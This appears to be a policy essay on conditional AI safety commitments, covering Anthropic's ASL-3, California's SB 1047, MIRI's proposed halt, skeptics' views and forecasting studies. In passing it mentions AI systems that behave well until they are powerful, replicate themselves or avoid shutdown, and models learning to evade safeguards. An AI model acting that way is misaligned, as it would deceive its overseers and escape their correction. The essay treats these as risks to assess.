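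He suggested that an independent body assess the safety of Anthropic's ASL-3 by choosing a panel of forecasters and experts with a representative range of views and having them estimate the chances of various disasters. He had asked some forecasters and safety researchers around him how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause extinction. Several put the annual chance above 1 percent, some as high as 5 percent. They were not a representative sample. Anthropic's ASL-3 models have now been in use for a year and a half without any such disaster, which is weak evidence against an estimate of 1 percent and somewhat stronger evidence against 5 percent.

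A numerical risk limit is only as reliable as the risk estimates compared with it. Campos himself stressed that nobody understands large AI models nearly as well as nuclear engineers understand how a reactor fails. He took this as a reason to demand more of developers, because in risk management "we don't know" counts as a failure. But a developer who can't estimate the risk would have to stop, so for the most advanced models his proposal may amount to a pause. Karnofsky later concluded that no single line separates acceptable from unacceptable risk.

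Campos had also anticipated the reply that RSPs were a first version and would become more ambitious. He asked for an example of an industry where that had happened within five years. Aviation, he said, had taken decades and "crashes after crashes". Karnofsky answered that individual companies revise their policies much faster than industries revise their standards. Anthropic did revise its policy quickly, reaching version 3.4 in less than three years, but one of the revisions removed its promise to pause.

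#### MIRI's halt

MIRI's November 2025 plan is based on the view that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building one, for decades if necessary.

The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

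To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. Because better algorithms would steadily make the limits less effective, the coalition would also ban some AI research. Countries that broke the agreement or stayed outside it would face sanctions at first, and possibly direct action to disrupt their projects. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

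The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, wide agreement about which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. This is also a conditional rule, but its default is a pause. Development resumes only once the conditions are met, so it stays paused even if people miss a warning.

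MIRI admits that its proposed agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments would acquire powers that they could abuse. MIRI also says that the political will doesn't exist, so it proposes to build up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. It points out that people who don't worry about misaligned AI might still support a halt because they fear unemployment, misuse or geopolitical upheaval. MIRI hopes, much as Karnofsky did, for a coalition of people with different reasons. It accepts smaller steps, but wants them to lead towards stopping.

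In the past few weeks, other pessimists have proposed ways to begin sooner. Westover's stopgaps include a law against using AI models less than six months old for AI research, and a cap on the computing power companies use for such research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the government to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

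## How risk skeptics and accelerationists have received it

Simeon Campos complained that the designers had offered a compromise only to people more optimistic than themselves. Many of those people didn't want it either. Some optimists accepted tests and disclosure as a sensible precaution, but few promised in advance to hold back a model. Some of the best-funded opponents of AI regulation fought even modest requirements when California tried to make them law.

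### California's attempt to make it law

Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, passed the California Senate in May 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan with testing procedures, an outside auditor and a way to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

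An early version of the bill also contained a condition that seemed well suited to skeptics. A developer that determined its model could not cause massive harm could, in principle, claim a "limited duty exemption" from the bill's other requirements by sending its reasoning to a new state office.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from a group of market-minded organisations and individuals, put this exemption first among its objections. It described the exemption as a demand that developers guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse a general-purpose technology. Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly objected in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), asking how a developer could prove a negative when the definitions of hazardous capabilities were vague and the standards kept changing.

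They had noticed a real difference from the companies' own policies. Under a typical RSP, a developer continues unless a test suggests danger. The exemption instead required the developer to vouch for its model, and a false statement to the state could lead to a perjury charge. Someone could sincerely think catastrophic misuse was far-fetched and still not want to swear to that about a model that didn't exist yet. The refusal shows that a conditional rule can lose optimists by shifting the burden of proof to developers, but it doesn't show that these skeptics secretly expected trouble.

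### The accelerationist case

Andreessen Horowitz had a lot of money at stake. In a letter to Wiener, the firm reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). A month earlier, its founders had written in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policies were the "#1 threat" to startups (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024).

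Midha thought legislators had become preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns". He compared AI models to databases. He expected attackers to use the models for faster phishing and misinformation, but thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. Taken alone, this is the kind of disagreement that conditional rules are supposed to bypass.

The firm gave other reasons why it expected to pay for more than a few tests. Startups that build products on a large model could suddenly lose access to it if the attorney general had it shut down. Investors and customers would have to allow for that possibility, so the rule could do damage even if it were never used. The firm also argued that a kill switch would give hackers something to attack, and that developers would have to build one into every model because they couldn't know before training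 which models the law would cover.

The computing power used to train AI models was increasing about fourfold a year, and the letter also predicted that the number of models covered by the law would at least triple within a year. It compared the bill's threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted supercomputers slower than a modern phone. Fixed thresholds do go out of date, but the comparison is misleading because the old controls limited operations per second, whereas the bill counted all the operations used in training. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that the letter gives for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

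Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the rules would favour large companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over startups that spend most of their money on computing. R Street's coalition shared this concern for startups but also complained that the bill would penalise whoever invested most, because a company that trained an expensive model would be regulated permanently, while a competitor could avoid regulation by training a similar model six months later, when computing was cheaper. These effects would work against each other, and neither letter includes an estimate of which would be larger.

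The last argument is about what people would lose by waiting. Midha wanted more investment in AI for defence and thought the bill would slow it while America's adversaries kept going. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) had gone much further, arguing that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that these deaths were a form of murder.

In the earlier worked example, the safeguards and any delay were expected to avert 80 units of harm. Anyone who puts their cost above that will reject the rule however likely they think the danger is, so putting off the argument over forecasts won't win them over. But costs that large would be more plausible for a long halt to the whole field than for a few months' wait on one model while people keep using the others. To apply this objection to a conditional pause, an accelerationist also has to expect triggers to fire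 often or pauses to last.

### The bill's other opponents

Many opponents were not accelerationists. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but feared harm to open-source AI. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, for which there was much more evidence. House Science Committee Democrats also warned the California Assembly speaker that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were significantly underdeveloped. Startups objected too, and more than 140 companies signed a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

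OpenAI's opposition is more revealing, because it had already accepted conditional commitments in its Preparedness Framework and at Seoul. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* recounts that in August OpenAI argued the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". In a press release archived by Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that he was asking AI labs to formalise safety evaluations they had already promised. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead. This was a respectable position, but Congress showed no sign of passing any.

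After legislators removed the perjury provision and the planned new regulator in August, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had also signed in Seoul, supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks, and warned that a law covering only the largest models could create a "false sense of security". In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of large systems.

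Triggers based on capabilities might answer that objection, but Midha had found "hazardous capabilities" too vague, and the House Democrats thought the tests weren't ready. Between them, the opponents objected to both kinds of trigger. Dangerous abilities are more relevant than a crude number like 10^26, but they are harder to define clearly.

The conditional form seems to have won over very few risk skeptics and accelerationists. SB 1047 was a poor test of the condition by itself, since it also included audits, penalties and a shutdown requirement. Still, its core demands were modest. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarised most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

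### Optimists who bought some insurance

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who described himself to 80,000 Hours as a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist", opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he recalled that he had suspected models would soon create new biological and cybersecurity risks, but had not been confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support a law.

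But Ball had publicly promised to reconsider if AI models developed "system 2 reasoning", the ability to reflect, catch mistakes and backtrack. Models at the time showed too little of it. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, Ball experimented with it for a few weeks and decided it met his condition. A year later he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

Ball said in advance what evidence would persuade him and acted on it when it came, which most people on either side have not done. But his promise was to support legislation, and it didn't commit anyone to holding back a model. SB 53 was also lighter than the vetoed bill, mainly requiring disclosure. Soon after the veto, he had told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general". So o1 seems to have changed his mind, but the new bill was also closer to his existing views.

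Ball remains cautious because regulation is hard to undo. SB 1047 would have written computing-power thresholds into law, and he thinks they were out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. He generally opposes planning policy around the speculative effects of breakthroughs that haven't happened, and he prefers measures that nobody is likely to regret. He took the same approach when he was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. A reader of his essay replied that waiting also commits society to a path. Ball himself expected AI politics to become coarser and more populist, so by the time the evidence was sufficient, good policy might be impossible to pass.

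Caleb Watney makes the insurance argument most plainly in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), where he points out that people buy fire extinguishers without expecting their houses to burn down. Watney leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. He takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, so he isn't speaking as a skeptic, but he aims the argument at readers who doubt that AI will take off quickly. He thinks many disputes about AI policy are really about which future will arrive, and that governments can hedge between the possibilities. For example, a federal AI testing centre able to do all the work set out for it in the Action Plan would cost the United States about $84 million a year.

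Watney would leave more undecided than Karnofsky, who wanted people to agree on the response beforehand. Watney doubts that anyone knows which technical red lines would be wise to enforce today, and cites a recent reversal among safety researchers. Two or three years ago, they mostly favoured including alignment research in models' training data so that models would understand what people wanted. Many now think the same material can teach models to evade safeguards. Watney would rather build institutions that can choose a response when the time comes, and says they should be ready to choose one that would look radical now.

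### Resilience instead of restriction

The most detailed skeptical position comes from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, as people and organisations learn to use it. They accept that AI can be dangerous but think the best places to stop most of the harm are outside the model.

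Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who uses AI to write a phishing email. The request is only for a persuasive message, which a marketing department might also want, so developers can't make the model refuse the attacker without blocking legitimate work. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work however the attacker wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, but would rely on controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which also stops terrorists who don't use AI. They would start with laboratory suppliers, whereas Karnofsky's sample commitment puts both of its safeguards on the model.

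Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning they think the danger of an AI system seizing control may turn out to be zero, and that research could help to find out. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the matter. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because further observation would do little to resolve the uncertainty.

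Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger of misaligned AI partly because organisations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. A more worrying system would behave well until it had enough power to act without restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that AI can also help to solve. Many pessimists would say that this assumes the hardest case is solvable.

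#### Why they doubt that compromise will work

"AI as Normal Technology" begins its policy recommendations by arguing that compromise is "unlikely to work", because measures that protect against one future can make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect everyone. Releasing models openly would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but might let a superintelligence loose if it isn't.

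A conditional rule postpones this dilemma by leaving models unrestricted until one crosses the threshold. Once one does, the pessimist wants it withheld, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want defenders to have it.

They also reject the usual probability estimates of AI risk because there is no record of similar cases or precise model to base them on. They would presumably decline to fill in the numbers in the earlier worked example. This should count in favour of a conditional rule, which depends less on a forecast than most alternatives. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An observed capability is better grounds for a restriction than a guess about the future, but they recommend only early warnings and readiness to change course.

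Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the SB 1047 fight reflects this concern about legitimacy. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars and advocates of progress. In their experience, many in the second group thought the government was exceeding its authority on grounds that convinced only people who already shared the bill's unstated premises. Sunstein's judges could agree on a result while keeping their theories out of the opinion, but these opponents guessed at the theory behind the bill and objected to it.

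*AGI is not a milestone*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in May 2025, challenges the basis for capability triggers. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. They argue that no level of capability marks the point at which humans lose control, because people decide how much power to hand over. They make a partial exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and want early warning of it in case it leads to sudden changes.

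The distinction works reasonably well for a company deciding whether to let AI run its accounts, but less well for weapons advice, where the terrorist gives the model its opportunity to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

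That essay argues that restrictions on AI companies need an especially strong justification if they target predicted harms, burden people who haven't caused the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the power to impose such restrictions would keep growing as models improved. They recall that the US government tried to restrict encryption, which now protects online banking, and that courts and later administrations undid those efforts. They therefore want anyone who proposes restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. A well-drafted conditional commitment is at least an attempt to do that, because it names the AI ability that would trigger a response and what the response would be.

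Narayanan and Kapoor are relaxed about some measures, such as voluntary tests before release, which they consider a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They admit that resilience, the alternative they prefer, has a serious weakness. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the federal government has been bad at supplying them. They expect that governments that don't invest in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective restrictions later.

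#### What they could agree on with the authors of AI 2027

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Two months later, they published a joint statement in Asterisk with three of that scenario's authors. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

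The five agreed on more than their reputations suggested. They all thought that alignment was unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during training and at its end, and governments to build enough expertise to follow what was happening. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that if companies built and deployed a strong form of artificial general intelligence within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

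None of the eleven points commits anyone to halting when a model reaches a given capability. The signatories agreed on how to look for danger and, to some extent, on how to limit the damage. The statement is good evidence for the designers' belief that people with opposite forecasts can endorse the same measures, but those measures all apply whether or not a trigger is met. Some of the shared forecasts have also held up poorly. The signatories expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and the mathematics AI systems have produced this year already makes that forecast look too cautious.

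People who start from opposite premises can also agree on fewer restrictions. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's central thesis but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that if AI is extraordinary, America and its allies have even more reason not to slow their defences while adversaries speed up. Becoming convinced that AI is dangerous may therefore make someone an accelerationist.

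### What 2025 and 2026 changed

Early in 2025 the political mood favoured those who rejected such commitments. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that speakers at the February summit told delegates, from the opening address onward, that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Presentations on companies' safety frameworks, which had been the main business of the Seoul summit, took place in hotels around Paris. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

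In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, ran $8 million of advertising in five states. SpaceWar reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regarded the institute's work as doomerism that would help China.

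In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. This was a change in Washington's behaviour, but not one that supporters of conditional rules would have chosen. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, mocked Andreessen and Horowitz, who had supported Trump in 2024 partly because of Biden's AI policies. Accelerationists had opposed conditional rules because they feared that officials would be able to stop a model whenever they liked, but officials did so without such rules. With a published trigger, developers would at least have known what to expect.

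OpenAI's leaders have moved the furthest towards the conditional idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the end of November that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted AI labs to agree on limits to the intelligence of their systems, with safeguards required before each step up. This resembles an industry-wide RSP. The proposal doesn't prove that Brockman regrets his political spending, because it would also restrain OpenAI's competitors, and an agreement between labs is easier to leave than a law.

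Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their emphasis more than their conclusions. On 10 November they announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, who had earlier proposed matching policy responses to conditions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects, and still consider resilience the most neglected defence.

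Kapoor and colleagues are now testing for recursive self-improvement themselves. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The team sees this as a sign of a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work. They plan to repeat the tests regularly on better models, which gives them something close to a trigger, but they have not said what anyone should do if the papers start to pass.

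Alarm has spread well beyond the AI safety community. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes a July statement, "We Must Act Now", signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. But the statement was only four sentences long, and people who agree that something must be done can still disagree about every threshold and safeguard.

### Agreement with the condition or confidence that it would never apply

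How signatories behave when a commitment becomes harder to escape is better evidence of their reasons than their signatures are. OpenAI accepted evaluations under its own policy, then opposed a bill that, on Senator Wiener's account, would have formalised them. Meta signed the Seoul promises while Andreessen sat on its board, and weeks later his firm was arguing that developers should bear no liability for their models. A director doesn't speak for a whole company, but voluntary promises evidently caused much less alarm in these circles than enforceable ones did. After the veto, Wiener's office pointed out that "voluntary commitments from industry are not enforceable".

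A company can also have honest reasons to promise something but oppose a law requiring it. It can correct a bad threshold in its own policy within weeks, while a legislature might take years to fix one in law. So OpenAI's opposition makes it less likely that the company had fully accepted being bound, but it doesn't show that the promise was empty.

The critics who wrote most about the subject mostly fit neither description. Narayanan and Kapoor would still doubt the value of restricting a model after it had proved dangerous, because they think determined attackers would get something similar within months. Midha wanted the law to apply to people who misuse models rather than to the models themselves. Their objections, which they made openly, apply to the promised response. Ball is the clearest example of an optimist who accepted a condition and kept to it, though he had promised only to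 reconsider a law.

Some optimists probably accepted the bargain because they expected it to require nothing of them. They had little reason to write about it, so they may be underrepresented in the public debate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) gives a supporter's view of what it took to win such people over. He writes that most policymakers, judging AI by what it could do at the time, thought it about as important as the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency, and were hard to persuade that it needed any rules. Advocates concentrated on measures such as transparency because those seemed to be all they could get.

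## Whether capability evidence can bring the sides together

People who make a conditional commitment put off an argument because they expect evidence to settle it. At a minimum, the evidence has to convince both sides that a model has the dangerous ability. Some supporters hoped it would also bring people's views of the danger closer together. Anthropic thought that when one of its models reached a threshold, the company could use its findings to persuade governments and other companies to act too.

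### What one test result does to two forecasts

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. Evaluators then report that a model can copy itself to other computers without help. Both people agree that such a report is three times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, tells them what to do:

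*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio here is 3, so each person's odds triple. The first person's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, which raises their probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent. The second person's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, which raises theirs from 50 percent to 75 percent. Although they saw the same report and agreed about what it means, they are now 72 percentage points apart instead of 49.

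To bring the first person to 50 percent, the result would have to be 99 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. The same result would take the second person to 99 percent. It is hard to think of a test that strong. Weaker results can together have a large effect, because the ratios of independent results multiply. Five such results, each with a ratio of 3, would bring the first person to 71 percent. But five evaluations of similar models by similar methods are far from independent.

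Failing to find the ability can narrow the gap more than finding it. Suppose evaluators would find the ability in 60 percent of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and in 20 percent of the cases where it isn't, which gives the ratio of 3. If they don't find it, the ratio is 40 to 80, or one half. The second person's estimate then falls to 33 percent, while the first person's is already too low to fall much.

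People may also disagree about the ratio itself. The first person might take the report as a sign that evaluators are catching problems early, and become less worried, while the second becomes more worried.

| What happens | First person | Second person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| Evaluators find the ability (ratio 3) | 2.9% | 75% | 72 |
| Evaluators don't find it (ratio ½) | 0.5% | 33% | 33 |
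| A result with a ratio of 99 | 50% | 99% | 49 |
| Evaluators find it, but the first person is reassured (ratios ½ and 3) | 0.5% | 75% | 74 |

This weakens conditional commitments less than it seems to, because their triggers concern capabilities. In the earlier worked example, *p* was the chance that a dangerous capability would arrive, and a convincing demonstration would bring everyone's *p* close to 1. The two people could still disagree about the end of the world, provided they both thought the promised safeguards were worth having. The arithmetic is a bigger problem for anyone who expects or needs test results to turn skeptics into pessimists, because the next step requires a much more demanding response.

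### Two months of trying to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought the two sides together in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the result. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and two experts in relevant fields. The other 11 participants were experts concerned about AI, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

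For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent.

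Even that small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

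The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Conditional commitments rely on almost exactly this kind of evidence.

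Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to this question to remove about 5 percent of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. In their example, a skeptic starts at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent. If evaluators found the abilities, the skeptic would move to 0.22 percent and the concerned participant to 30.5 percent, widening the gap from 22.7 points to 30.3. If evaluators didn't find them, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The expected gap is slightly smaller than the original only because both people thought evaluators probably wouldn't find the abilities.

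These forecasts imply likelihood ratios of about 1.5 for the concerned participant and 1.1 for the skeptic, so neither thought the finding would be strong evidence of a coming catastrophe. The median skeptic took it more seriously and would have raised their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but gave the finding only a 1 percent chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance and would not have become more worried. Some in that group thought the finding would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others would have been reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

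The skeptics' tenfold increase is the study's best support for what the designers of conditional commitments believed. Skeptics gave little weight to chains of theoretical argument, but many were willing to change their minds if shown a dangerous ability in practice. A move from one in a thousand to one in a hundred could matter a lot for policy. One skeptic said that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high".

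Some other results are less encouraging. Whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release made no difference to the median forecast on either side. The skeptics would have changed their forecasts most based on whether superforecasters changed their minds, and the concerned group based on whether five well-known alignment researchers did. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said they would ignore the answer. People may also ignore an evaluator's report if they think the evaluator belongs to the other camp.

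The study was small, the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and most of the cruxes couldn't be reliably ranked from the sample. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published a version in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and much has happened since.

### Wrong about speed

Most people who expected slow progress turned out to be wrong. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given an average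 probability of only 9.7 percent to AI benchmark results that had since occurred.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent in September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds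 of other important open problems.

Todd scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue, so the scores don't show whether the people who got them wrong also changed their view of the risk. The 2023 study suggests that many of them had no strong reason to. The median skeptic already gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, slightly more than the concerned group did. Such a skeptic's view of the risk therefore didn't depend on AI staying weak. Participants also estimated how their view of the risk would change if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12 percent if it did and 0.10 percent if it didn't, while the concerned group would have been slightly less worried if it did.

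Fast AI progress should matter more to skeptics whose main argument was about timing. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median in the concerned group was 2045. Someone who thought 2100 was too early for an AI catastrophe has now seen several events happen years or decades earlier than forecast, and ought to be less sure. But skeptics who think that killing everyone is extremely hard, or that society would respond well to early signs of danger, learn little about either from AI's performance on a mathematics test. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth, and skeptics can fairly count that as a success.

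One of the cruxes will eventually provide a direct measure. It was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 percent or more, up from about 0.4 percent. The skeptics gave this a 5 percent chance, and the concerned group gave it 30 percent. Until someone asks the superforecasters again, it is safer to say only that the evidence has changed many people's views about how fast AI is improving, because changes in their views about catastrophe are much harder to document.

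### The first threshold that mattered

Karnofsky used biological weapons as his example to explain conditional commitments, and they were also the first serious test of the idea. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4, without having shown that the model was dangerous. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

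The company later called its position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 95 percent of the models able to guide a novice to a weapon would pass a biology quiz, as would 60 percent of the models unable to do so. A harmless model is then eight times as likely to fail as a dangerous one, so a fail is a good reason to worry less. A dangerous model is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a harmless one. The quiz is therefore useful while models fail it, but once they all pass, it provides very little evidence about which ones are dangerous.

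Acting on this kind of evidence was a reasonable safety precaution, because if Anthropic had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, it might have waited until somebody used it to cause harm. But the evidence was poor for persuading anyone else. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. It had hoped the thresholds would create consensus, but only a little had materialised.

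### 153 novices in a laboratory

A better test would be to give AI to people with no training and watch what they can do at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI companies' safety classifiers were switched off.

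Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies they needed. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent versus 55.3 percent), but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit. In *Does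 frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, described the overall pattern as a positive trend.

The result was surprising because the models had done so well on tests outside the lab. METR (2026), which had a researcher on the trial, noted that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did far better on computer-based tasks than novices without it, and could outperform experts on some tasks relevant to biosecurity. The study tested two small groups, ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one, and involved no physical lab work.

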